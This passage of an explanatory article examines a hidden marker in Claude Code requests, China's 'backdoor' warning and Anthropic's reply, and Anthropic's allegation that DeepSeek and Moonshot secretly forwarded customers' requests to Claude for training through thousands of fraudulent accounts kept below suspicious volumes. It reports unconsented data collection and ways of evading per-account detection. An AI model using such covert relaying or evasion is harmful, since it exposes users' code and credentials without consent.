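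The marker contained no identity-related identifiers. The platform may have meant the user's email address, which the client sent in a separate sentence beside the date, or the device identifier elsewhere in the request, since both fit the description. But in that case the advice to upgrade makes little sense. Upgrading would have removed the marker but probably not the email address or the device identifier, because nobody has reported that Anthropic removed either of them.

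CBS News, using a report by the news agency AFP, said the data was sent "back to Anthropic's servers", while Reuters said only "remote servers". The Reuters wording is safer because the marker reached Anthropic only if the gateway forwarded it.

On consent the platform was simply right. Anthropic had neither asked users nor told them.

The word "backdoor" is the weakest part of the warning, since the marker gave nobody access to a computer. The platform could have accurately called it a hidden report about users' settings. That warning would still have been worth issuing, though perhaps less alarming than a ministry wanted during a dispute with an American company.

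The Chinese ministry's platform gave more moderate advice than its language suggested. It told users to uninstall or upgrade Claude Code and urged organisations to monitor their network traffic. Ordinary monitoring, which records where traffic goes and how much there is, would not have revealed the marker, because the request went to an address the user had entered and was at most two bytes longer than usual. An organisation would have had to read the text of the requests. The advice to upgrade was also rather odd, because Anthropic refuses to sell Claude Code in China.

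### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic had not answered AFP when the agency reported the warning, but it responded within about a day. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the users in China whom the platform was advising to uninstall Claude Code were not supposed to be using it. *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code* (Asokan, 2026) reports that the company described the code as a way of stopping unauthorised use. *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* (McCann, 2026) reports that it rejected the word "backdoor".

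The reply is consistent with what Anthropic had said in February about not selling Claude in China. It answers one complaint quite well, because someone who used a false address to get an account has little reason to be surprised that the seller looks for false addresses. It also explains why the lists and time zones were Chinese. Anthropic is right about the backdoor too.

But the platform's best-supported criticism was about consent, and the reply doesn't address it. Breaking a company's terms isn't consenting to a secret check. Anthropic could have closed these users' accounts without hiding anything in their requests.

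The reply also does not address users outside China. The phrase "not supposed to be using it" could not apply to programmers in Berlin or San Diego who used permitted gateways, and they had the strongest claim to an explanation. Anthropic did not use the reply to explain what its servers had done with the marker, which would have been the most effective answer to a government accusing it of collecting identities.

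### What followed

Within a week of the warning, trade publications were presenting the affair as a problem for companies in general. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) said the affair was pushing companies to look harder at what AI coding tools report and how they treat developers' data. There is little public evidence that companies outside China have stopped using Claude Code because of the marker. The only ban named in the main reports is Alibaba's.

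A later claim by Anthropic bears on whether the marker could have worked. In its September report, the company alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept answers for training. Commenters on Hacker News had speculated in general terms about something similar.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs that they came from Claude Code or similar programs, then forwarded some of them to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot did something similar with people who thought they were using its Kimi models, relaying almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. That is fewer than six requests a day per account, which would look normal to anyone checking the accounts one by one.

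A marked request would have looked far less normal. If the customer was using an affected version of Claude Code and DeepSeek forwarded the date sentence unchanged, Anthropic received the keyword apostrophe through an account with no visible connection to DeepSeek.

Whether this ever happened is unknown. Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek covers two weeks in July, when only people who had not updated Claude Code would still have been sending the marker. Its total for Moonshot covers May to July, which overlaps with the marker's last two months, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those requests came from Claude Code. The company doesn't mention the marker in its account of how it detects distillation, and it has not published its evidence for the forwarding.

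If the allegation is true, it also complicates the advice that Chinese users received in July. A programmer who kept Claude Code but switched to DeepSeek's model to be safe from Anthropic may have had whole files of code forwarded to Anthropic anyway. Anthropic says the relayed material included a Chinese technology company's internal plans for an AI programme and working passwords for a Russian government database. The customers had not consented to this either, and it involved far more data than the marker's three bits.
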